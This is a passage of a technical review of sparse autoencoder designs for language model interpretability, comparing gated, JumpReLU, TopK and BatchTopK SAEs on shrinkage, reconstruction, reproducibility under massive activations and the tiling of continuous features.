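For example, suppose two features at right angles are both present with strength 1, and each has a matching latent. With $\lambda = 1$, both gate values are 0.5, so the auxiliary reconstruction is missing half of each feature. Gradient descent can reduce this error by turning each latent's decoder direction slightly towards the other feature. Inputs with only one of the features initially produce no gradient against this turn, because the missing part lies along the latent's own direction. A standard SAE has no frozen copy of the decoder, so the same error can turn the real decoder directions. Features that often occur together can therefore end up with decoder directions that are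 too close.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested design choices on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. Letting the auxiliary loss update the decoder, instead of freezing the decoder for that loss, made the SAEs worse. Removing the scaling parameter made them slightly worse.

They also tried giving the two paths separate encoder rows. This worked slightly worse than sharing rows, even though separate rows keep the L1 penalty from affecting the directions that the magnitude path uses.

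### Results at matched compute

Besides GELU-1L, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. In each layer they used three kinds of activation vector: the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP (the layer's block of ordinary neurons). They repeated the training with different penalty weights.

The gated loss runs the decoder twice, so a training step takes up to 50% more compute. The standard SAEs therefore had 50% more latents, to make the comparison fair. On Gemma-7B, the standard SAE had 196,608 latents and the gated one had 131,072.

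They measured quality by loss recovered, which is 100% if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with the original vectors, and 0% if it does no better than with zeros. The table shows pairs of SAEs with nearly equal loss recovered, along with $\gamma$, the measure of shrinkage from the previous section.

| Activation vectors | Loss recovered, standard / gated | L0, standard / gated | $\gamma$, standard / gated |
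|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, residual stream | 97.15% / 97.14% | 27.8 / 12.3 | 0.879 / 0.997 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, attention | 85.95% / 85.85% | 32.6 / 14.8 | 0.802 / 1.003 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, MLP | 87.23% / 87.81% | 56.8 / 24.4 | 0.894 / 1.004 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP | 78.44% / 78.41% | 79.8 / 38.3 | 0.919 / 0.993 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28, attention | 73.29% / 73.39% | 91.9 / 27.8 | 0.817 / 0.988 |

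In these pairs, the gated SAE used less than half as many active latents. At nearly every site, gated SAEs recovered more loss than standard ones at the same L0.

The percentages of loss recovered are comparable only within a row. In layer 13 of Gemma-7B, one gated SAE on the residual stream recovers 99.25% of the loss but still adds 0.21 to the language model's loss. Replacing that layer's MLP output with zeros adds only 0.05.

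L0 may also exaggerate the advantage, because it counts a latent that barely fires the same as one that fires strongly. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning these after training, which takes little compute, might close some of the gap.

The evidence on shrinkage is clearer. On Pythia-2.8B, $\gamma$ ranges from 0.985 to 1.012 for the reported gated SAEs and from 0.554 to 1.021 for the standard ones. Gated training can still fail in other ways, as with one gated SAE on Gemma-7B that has a $\gamma$ of 2.56.

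A value near 1 is expected because the first term of the loss has no penalty, but such a value doesn't show that every latent has the right strength.

### The rating study

Better reconstructions are of little use to interpretability researchers if the latents become harder to understand, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked people to rate randomly chosen latents from both types of SAE. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They rated whether each latent had an explanation ("yes", "maybe" or "no") without knowing which SAE it came from.

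With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether gated latents are more interpretable gave $p = .060$, which is not significant at the usual .05 level. The advantage was largest for MLP outputs, at 0.40, and close to zero for attention outputs and the residual stream.

The study makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely, but it doesn't establish an improvement. The raters were also not independent. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues disclose in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, that every rater was an author or a colleague of the authors.

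The raters also concentrated on the inputs where a latent fired most strongly. A latent can have an obvious meaning on those inputs even if its weaker activations don't follow any quantity. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about whether the corrected magnitudes mean anything. They also don't show that the language model uses the latents' directions. The peer-reviewed version warns that human interpretability may be only weakly related to whether the model uses them.

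### Correcting only the magnitudes

Gated SAEs could be better only because they remove shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on GELU-1L using the repair from the previous section, "baseline + rescale & shift", which adds a scaling factor and a shift to each latent of a frozen standard SAE.

The result has the same architecture as a gated SAE and, in this comparison, the same width. But its encoder and decoder directions come from training with the ordinary L1 loss, and the same latents fire on the same inputs as before. Any improvement over the standard SAE must therefore come from better magnitudes.

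The repair removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap in loss recovered between standard and gated SAEs remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to the gated SAEs' better encoder and decoder directions. If they are right, the L1 penalty also changes the direction a latent represents and the inputs on which it fires.

Another experiment measured how good the decoder directions are on their own. It replaced the trained encoders with gradient pursuit, an iterative algorithm that chooses latents from each dictionary and sets their activations. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best standard dictionary was about as good as the best gated one.

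The standard dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, and the gated one from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Among standard SAEs, those trained with a weaker penalty often learned better dictionaries. Even for reconstructions with only 10 latents, a dictionary trained at an L0 of around 100 did better than one trained at around 10.

The L1 loss can produce good decoder directions if the penalty is weak, but the SAE's own encoder then activates many latents on each input. A strong penalty reduces the number of active latents but makes the dictionary worse. The gated SAE largely avoids this trade-off. Its encoder also came closer to the results of gradient pursuit than the standard encoder did, so the improvement probably doesn't come from the decoder alone.

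### Steps that the language model does not have

Rajamanoharan and colleagues worry that their encoder might fit the activation vectors in ways unrelated to how the language model works. The encoder contains step functions, so it is more flexible than the model's attention heads and MLPs, which have none.

They saw no sign of this in their evaluations, which used text the SAEs had not trained on. But they acknowledge that these evaluations don't test whether the latents correspond to intermediate variables in the model's computation. The jump also causes a practical problem for integrated gradients. This method estimates how much a latent matters by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs, and that sum can miss a sudden jump.

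The jump can make a continuous variable look categorical. If a feature's strength increases smoothly across a set of texts, a gated latent stays at zero up to the threshold and then becomes clearly active. A researcher who saw only the latent might conclude that the model has a boundary there, although the threshold's position depends on the SAE's penalty weight.

### Later comparisons

Anthropic's interpretability team repeated part of the work in June 2024 and described the results as preliminary. They found that gated SAEs had much lower error than standard ones at a given L0. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of latents active, did about as well as gated ones. When the team rated 100 latents without knowing their source, they saw no clear difference in quality.

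They also cautioned that a method might lower the error by fixing shrinkage while leaving the directions unchanged. The rescale-and-shift experiment is evidence against this for gated SAEs, though only on a one-layer model. Anthropic's own figures also suggest that the dictionary changed, because a change in magnitudes alone would not alter how often latents fire. In a gated SAE with an L0 of 37, 4,998 latents fired on more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 in a standard SAE with an L0 of 38.

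Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *SAEBench*, training over 200 SAEs of seven types on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Gated SAEs ranked fourth for reconstruction at an L0 below 100, behind TopK, its variant BatchTopK, and JumpReLU, which has a threshold but no separate gate. Standard SAEs came last.

Reconstruction scores did not reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing width, ranked just below gated SAEs on reconstruction but first on five of the benchmark's eight metrics. Gated SAEs also scored worse on feature absorption than a design with a modified sparsity penalty. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent fires instead.

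Small differences in these rankings may not mean much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the benchmark, advises against using two of its metrics and finds more random variation in the others than researchers had assumed. Shi and colleagues add that comparisons of gated and TopK SAEs differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and handle latents that never fire.

It is also unclear whether better reconstruction helps in practice. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the gains of newer designs did not carry over to sparse probing in difficult conditions. In sparse probing, researchers try to detect a concept using only a few latents.

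Recent papers compare against gated SAEs less often. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, and neither *SynthSAEBench* (2026) nor *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests gated SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still tests them, on models from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B. The thresholded encoder remains in wide use, since a gated encoder with shared rows is a JumpReLU encoder. But JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold directly during training, without an auxiliary reconstruction.

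## JumpReLU and TopK: limiting how many latents fire, not how strongly

A gated SAE still uses an L1 penalty to determine which latents fire, and its training needs a frozen copy of the decoder to keep that penalty from affecting how strongly they fire. Two designs from mid-2024 need neither. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and add a fixed penalty to the loss for every latent that fires. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each input. Neither design penalizes a latent more for firing more strongly, so neither pushes activations to shrink.

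### A fixed cost for each active latent

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from a standard SAE and replace its ReLU with

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the pre-activation, the number that a latent's encoder row and bias produce before the activation function. The threshold $\theta$ is positive, and each latent has its own. The loss penalises L0 directly:

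$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

As before, a latent exactly matches a feature of strength $g$. If the latent stays off, the squared error is $g^2$. If it fires, the error is zero and the penalty is $\lambda$. Firing lowers the loss only when $g^2 > \lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, features of strength 1.1 and 10 produce activations of 1.1 and 10. An L1 penalty with the same weight would reduce these to 0.6 and 9.5.

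Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction doesn't change L0, so this loss no longer requires decoder directions to have a fixed length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the constraint in their experiments, but later found that dropping it didn't affect the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction.

Researchers have also tried penalties that lie between L1 and L0. A tanh penalty adds $\tanh(a)$ for an activation of $a$, which levels off at 1 as $a$ grows. In the one-latent case with $\lambda = 1$, it turns strengths of 1 and 2 into 0.67 and 1.96, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 under L1. A method called p-annealing penalises the sum of $a^p$. It starts at $p = 1$, which is the L1 penalty, and lowers $p$ during training, so the penalty on an active latent depends less and less on how strongly it fires. These penalties have ordinary gradients but still shrink activations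 somewhat.

### How the threshold gets a gradient

Like the gates of a gated SAE, the thresholds get no useful gradient from the loss on a single input. If a latent's threshold is 0.8 and its pre-activation is 1.3, the latent still outputs 1.3 when the threshold moves to 0.81.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.81 does change the average loss over all inputs, because the latent stops firing on the few inputs with pre-activations between those values. On each of them, the squared error rises by about $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda = 1$, so the average loss falls. At a threshold of 1, the two effects balance, as calculated above.

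Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the general formula for latent $i$ with decoder direction $d_i$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[ I_i(x) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold affects. $I_i$ is the increase in squared error when the latent switches off. By convention, a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half on. In the one-latent case this leaves an error of $\theta/2$ along $d_i$, so $I = \theta^2$.

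In this formula, a latent's threshold also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If other latents already supply 0.2 of the feature, switching this latent off adds less reconstruction error, so with $\lambda = 1$ its threshold settles at 1.22 instead of 1.

Training estimates this gradient from a batch by counting the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold, a technique called kernel density estimation. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs fall in a window of width 0.1 centred on the threshold of 0.8. The estimated density is $20/(1000 \times 0.1) = 0.2$, and the gradient is about $0.2 \times (0.64 - 1) = -0.072$. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the threshold.

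In practice, this estimate comes from a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the exact function but uses a substitute for its derivative. When the pre-activation is inside the window, which has width $\varepsilon$, the substitute for the derivative of the latent's output with respect to $\theta$ is $-\theta/\varepsilon$. This spreads the jump of height $\theta$ evenly over the window. For the step that counts the latent in L0, the substitute is $-1/\varepsilon$. Both substitutes are zero outside the window. Averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives exactly the density estimate.

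A small window width, or bandwidth, makes the gradient noisy because few inputs fall inside the window, but a large one includes inputs that a small change in the threshold wouldn't affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers. They used a rectangular window, but smoother shapes such as a Gaussian gave similar results.

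Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the L0 penalty. The encoder rows, biases and decoder directions get their gradients only from the reconstruction error, so the penalty does not directly affect how strongly an active latent fires.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output after layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens. They mainly measured how much the language model's loss increased when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original vectors.

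At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently increased the language model's loss less than gated SAEs did. They did about as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. They also take less compute to train, because they need neither a second reconstruction nor a partial sort of the latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the design a mild improvement. They published results for only one language model, but mention preliminary experiments on Pythia models that gave very similar results.

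JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They never exceeded 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents, but even fifty of them would add at least 5 to L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

The researchers tested interpretability in two ways. In the first, five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs on whether each responded mostly to one thing. The raters saw examples from the full range of each latent's activations, not just the strongest. The ratings were similar for all three types.

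In the second test, Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explained 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. For each latent, it read texts marked with the latent's activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activation on every token. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents from the same type of SAE. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, though still above zero.

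This second test is more relevant to graded quantities because Gemini had to predict activation strengths rather than make a yes-or-no judgement. However, Gemini made these predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanation. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a latent whose activations are all half as large as they should be gets the same score as a correct one.

### TopK and BatchTopK

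In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted a method that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013 under the name "k-sparse autoencoder". The encoder computes all pre-activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The main loss is just the squared error. The researcher chooses L0 directly by setting $k$, instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it.

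In a TopK SAE, a latent that never makes the top $k$ gets no gradient from the main loss, so training needs extra measures to keep latents active. Without them, up to 90% of latents stopped firing in some of Gao and colleagues' SAEs. They initialized each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder direction and added a small auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of latents were inactive in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activation vectors from GPT-4.

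Gao and colleagues expected a fixed $k$ to be suboptimal because every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda instead keep the $Bk$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so an input can have more or fewer than $k$ active latents.

Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch contains two inputs. The pre-activations are 5, 3 and 2 on the first input, and 4, 0.9 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 3 from the first and 4 and 0.9 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input has three active latents and the second has one.

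Using the batch rule after training would make an input's latents depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Researchers therefore replace it with a single threshold for all latents, estimated from the training data, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this step as a switch to JumpReLU. After the change, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold.

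*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* considers it a major drawback of JumpReLU that reaching a particular L0 takes costly tuning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested one solution, which replaces the penalty with

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2.$$

On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs ended up close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as before.

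### Re-optimising only the strengths

Gao and colleagues test directly for shrinkage. They run a trained SAE on an input and record which latents fire. They then keep those latents and the decoder fixed and search for the non-negative activations that minimize squared error. If the new activations are systematically higher than the SAE's, the SAE's were too low.

In the two-latent example from the discussion of the Lasso, the true strengths were 1 and 2, and an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ reduced them to 0.969 and 1.969. Re-optimising without the penalty restores 1 and 2 exactly.

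In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the test raised the activations of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on average. TopK activations typically changed less and had no tendency to rise or fall. The paper covers SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family, but doesn't specify which model was used for this test. The new activations improved reconstruction for both types of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them, so the remaining difference must come from the decoder directions or the choice of latents.

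Bal repeated the test on a toy network that compressed 32 synthetic features, each absent 95% of the time, into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activation vectors and ran the test on 5,000 new vectors.

| SAE | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Average change in active strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
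| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The last column confirms the original finding, at least for a toy network. The L1 activations were far too low, and the TopK activations were unbiased on average.

But the TopK SAE's error also fell by almost two thirds, so many of its individual activations were far from their best values. Some were too high and others too low, and these errors cancelled out in the average. For example, if the true strength is 1 on two inputs and a latent outputs 0.8 and 1.2, the latent has no bias, but its outputs differ even though the true strengths are the same.

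The activations found by the test also may not equal the features' true strengths, because the test only finds those that best rebuild the vector with the latents available. If the SAE has failed to activate a latent for some feature, re-optimisation may raise the activations of overlapping latents to compensate.

Most of the L1 SAE's extra error in this setting seems to come from how strongly its latents fire. In Bal's main comparison, the average squared errors were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the reductions in the table would leave about 0.0013 and 0.0037, giving L1 the lower error. But L1's decoder directions were worse. Only 77% of the represented features had a close match among them, compared with 100% for TopK.

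### What happens to weak values

Both designs still lose information about weak values. With a threshold of 1, true strengths of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1 become 0, 0 and 1.1. The latent's output is correct for the third strength, but for the first two it is the same as if the feature were absent. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that values below a limit are known only to be below it.

Censoring also distorts averages. The true average of the three strengths is 0.77. Averaging the latent's activation over all three inputs gives 0.37, which is too low, while averaging over only the inputs where it fires gives 1.1, which is too high.

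TopK has no fixed threshold, so whether a weak latent fires depends on how strongly other latents respond to the same input. The table shows one latent's output as its feature gets stronger. For TopK, $k$ is 2, and the latent competes with two others for the two places.

| Feature's strength | L1, $\lambda = 1$ | JumpReLU, threshold 1 | TopK, competitors at 2 and 0.5 | TopK, competitors at 2 and 1.5 |
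|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The same feature strength of 1.1 produces an activation of 1.1 in one context and zero in the other. If a researcher plots such a latent against temperature in a set of texts, gaps in the plot may reflect what else the texts are about.

In one of Bal's experiments, a poorer TopK SAE with $k = 13$ had a latent whose pre-activation was so close to the cutoff that tiny rounding differences between the Linux and Windows builds of the same software changed the results. On Linux, 18 features had a closely matching latent, and 3 of these latents never fired when their feature was present. On Windows, the numbers were 19 and 4.

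Losing weak activations also has benefits, since many of them are noise. Gao and colleagues tested this with Neuron to Graph, a program that describes a latent by the short token patterns that make it fire. For SAEs of the same width and similar L0, the descriptions of TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as large a share of the latents' firings as those of ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. They concluded that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. But these scores only count whether a latent fires, so they don't show whether TopK also removes weak activations that track a real quantity.

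Increasing $k$ after training does not reliably recover the missing values. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improves when $k$ is slightly above its original value, then gets substantially worse as $k$ increases further. The pre-activations below the cutoff had no effect on the main loss during training, so they need not be accurate measures of feature strength. Adding a second loss term with four times as many active latents fixed this, but made reconstruction at the original $k$ slightly worse.

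Training a JumpReLU autoencoder with a smaller penalty weight recovers some weak values. In the one-latent case, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.25 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, so the latent fires at a strength of 0.9.

### One large component, several latents

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, describes a side effect of removing the penalty on magnitude. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. They affect how the model directs its attention and often depend little on the text. Because they are so large, most of the variance among activation vectors can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9%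 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

An SAE can represent such a component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point only partly along it if their other parts cancel. For example, two latents with decoder directions $(0.25,\ 0.968)$ and $(0.25,\ {-0.968})$ can rebuild the component $(10, 0)$ if both have an activation of 20. Their contributions add up to 10 in the first entry and cancel in the second.

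| Representation | Latent activations | L0 | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned latent | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Two partly aligned latents | 20 and 20 | 2 | 40 |

Both reconstructions are exact, so a TopK SAE with $k \geq 2$ has the same loss in either case, while an L1 penalty is four times as large for the pair. Delisle and Tan prove more generally that if each direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with a component of length $a$, each of the two activations is $a/(2\cos\varphi)$, and their sum is smallest when $\varphi = 0$. As $\varphi$ approaches 90°, the activations grow without limit.

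The activations in such a pair therefore don't measure the intensity of the component. Here both are 20 when the component has length 10, and a different pair would give other values. The usual checks for shrinkage don't detect this, because the reconstruction is exact, so the bias measure $\gamma$ is 1, and re-optimising the strengths leaves both at 20.

Such pairs also distort measures of a latent's importance. Removing one latent leaves the other's sideways part uncanceled and gives a squared error of 400, while removing both gives only 100.

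In real SAEs, these latents should differ from one training run to the next, since many sets fit equally well. Delisle and Tan tested this on the middle layer of GPT-2, using TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents and $k = 64$. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss increased when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a decoder direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They then added an L1 term with weight $\beta$ to the TopK loss and trained five SAEs at each value of $\beta$.

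| $\beta$ | Share of the 50 most important latents found in another run | Share of all latents | L0 | Unexplained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 0.1387 |

The most important latents were the least reproducible without the L1 term, but nearly all of them reappeared in other runs once it was added, while L0 and the reconstruction error barely changed. A small penalty on magnitude can thus affect which solution training reaches when several reconstruct equally well. On Pythia-1.4B, an L1 weight of 0.1 raised the proportion of the top 50 latents shared across runs from 10% to 94%. A weight of 10 was too large, leaving only about 8 latents active per token and more than doubling the unexplained variance outside PC1.

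In GPT-2, the L1 term left many latents partly aligned with PC1 instead of replacing them with one aligned latent. At $\beta = 0.3$, these partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, and their total number had risen from about 65 to 1,307 per SAE. The penalty seems to have made the runs converge on the same latents, since 72% of them reappeared in other runs, compared with 3% before.

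Gated SAEs have an L1 penalty on the gates but not on the strengths. On GPT-2, adding an L1 term on the strengths raised the shared proportion of the top 50 from 11% to 98%. Delisle and Tan also tested the term with a smaller weight of 0.1, letting it affect only part of the SAE. The proportion was 89% when the term changed only the parameters that set the magnitudes, and 10% when it changed only the encoder rows that the gates also use.

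The problem depends on both the language model and the SAE. The table shows what percentage of the 50 most important latents are shared for each of five types of SAE.

| Language model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
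| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

The JumpReLU column needs some caution because these SAEs set their thresholds from the data on a schedule instead of learning them through the L0 penalty. With that penalty, a second latent for the same component would add $\lambda$ to the loss. This would favor a single latent, but only weakly, because the added loss doesn't grow with the activations.

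Massive activations also worsen the competition between latents in TopK. On tokens that have them, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which leaves almost no active latents for anything else the token represents.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan keep the TopK loss but remove PC1 from the activation vectors before training and add it back to the reconstructions afterwards. In the models with the problem, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell in every model they tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

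### What open releases use

The main public collections of SAEs now use JumpReLU or TopK. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four existing collections with the one it introduces, Qwen3-Instruct SAE.

| Collection | Language models | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU |
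| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | JumpReLU |

He et al. chose JumpReLU partly because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. They also trained towards a target L0 of 80 or 160.

Preprocessing activation vectors before training can protect SAEs from massive activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for example, rescale every vector to the same length first. Delisle and Tan compared the share of variance left unexplained outside PC1 with the share left unexplained overall. The two were within about 5% of each other in the typical SAE from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection. In Gemma Scope 2, the share outside PC1 was typically about twice the overall share. In Qwen-Scope it was almost 100 times as high, but the gap nearly disappeared when they left out the extremely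 long vectors, which Qwen-Scope's developers had also excluded from training.

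## Points on a circle: why one continuous variable can take many latents

Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, but an SAE trained on points from a circle can lower its loss further by using dozens. Each point adds less to the loss when a decoder direction passes close to it, and only a dense ring of directions passes close to every point.

### The cost of falling between two directions

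Place $n$ decoder directions of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1. A point midway between two neighbouring directions is at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. If both latents fire with activation $a$, their sideways parts cancel and their contributions add up to a vector of length $2a\cos(\pi/n)$. This length has to be 1, so $a = 1/(2\cos(\pi/n))$, and the two activations have the L1 sum

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}.$$

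A point that lies on a latent's direction needs only that latent, with an activation of 1. For a point between two adjacent directions, at an angle $\varphi$ from their midpoint, the activations sum to $\cos\varphi/\cos(\pi/n)$. Averaged over the circle, this sum is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$.

| Latents | L1 sum at a midpoint | Average L1 sum | Worst squared error if only one latent may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
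| 4 | 1.414 | 1.273 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 1.082 | 1.055 | 0.146 |
| 24 | 1.009 | 1.006 | 0.017 |

The sum can't fall below 1, because arrows with a total length under 1 can't reach a point at distance 1. Adding latents brings the average closer to this floor, but each further reduction is much smaller. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the average by 0.218, going from 8 to 24 lowers it by 0.049, and all further latents together could lower it by only 0.006. The data have one variable regardless of the number of latents, and nothing in the data divides the circle into 8 or 24 parts.

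*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) traces this incentive to shrinkage. Suppose an SAE has one latent along each axis of the plane, and a point has two positive coordinates. The penalty lowers both activations by $\lambda/2$, leaving a reconstruction error of length $\lambda/\sqrt2$ along the diagonal. Adding a third latent in that direction with a small activation $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error by about $\sqrt2\,\lambda\varepsilon$ and increases the penalty by only $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the loss falls. In $d$ dimensions the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes $\sqrt d$, so the extra latent reduces the loss more as $d$ grows.

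They prove that adding such a direction lowers the average loss on a sphere of fixed radius, even though the original directions already span the whole space. The penalty only has to be weak enough that every coordinate stays active on some inputs. Their proof assumes the best possible activations for each input, which an encoder may not be able to produce.

### When the number of active latents is limited

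The last column of the table covers an SAE that may use only one latent per point. Its best reconstruction is the point's projection onto the nearest direction, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2(\pi/n)$ midway between two neighboring directions.

A penalty on L0 therefore also favors tiling. Suppose each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. With 4 latents, a point midway between two of them needs both for an exact reconstruction, so the loss is 0.2. With 24, a single latent adds 0.1 and leaves an error of 0.017, for a total of 0.117. The loss falls by over 40%, compared with 29% for the L1 sum at the same point.

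For TopK, the incentive depends on $k$. If the data are points on one circle and $k = 2$, four latents already give zero error and more can't help. If $k = 1$, more latents always help. Dalili and Mahdavi generalise this to a feature that fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions. If at most $k < d$ latents may fire, the number of latents needed to bring every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

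$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. On a circle with $k = 1$ the exponent is 1, so halving the distance doubles the bound. In eight dimensions with $k = 1$ the exponent is 7, and halving the distance multiplies the bound by 128. It drops to 1 at $k = 4$, and at $k = 8$ a basis is enough.

A wide dictionary isn't enough to make a TopK SAE tile a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data by adding points from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, tori, helices and flat disks. Their TopK SAEs had 512 latents, more than ten per manifold. Near $k = 4$, the SAEs captured each manifold, reconstructing it well with a small fixed group of latents. At lower $k$, the SAEs split manifolds across unrelated groups of latents, and at higher $k$, many redundant latents fired on each point.

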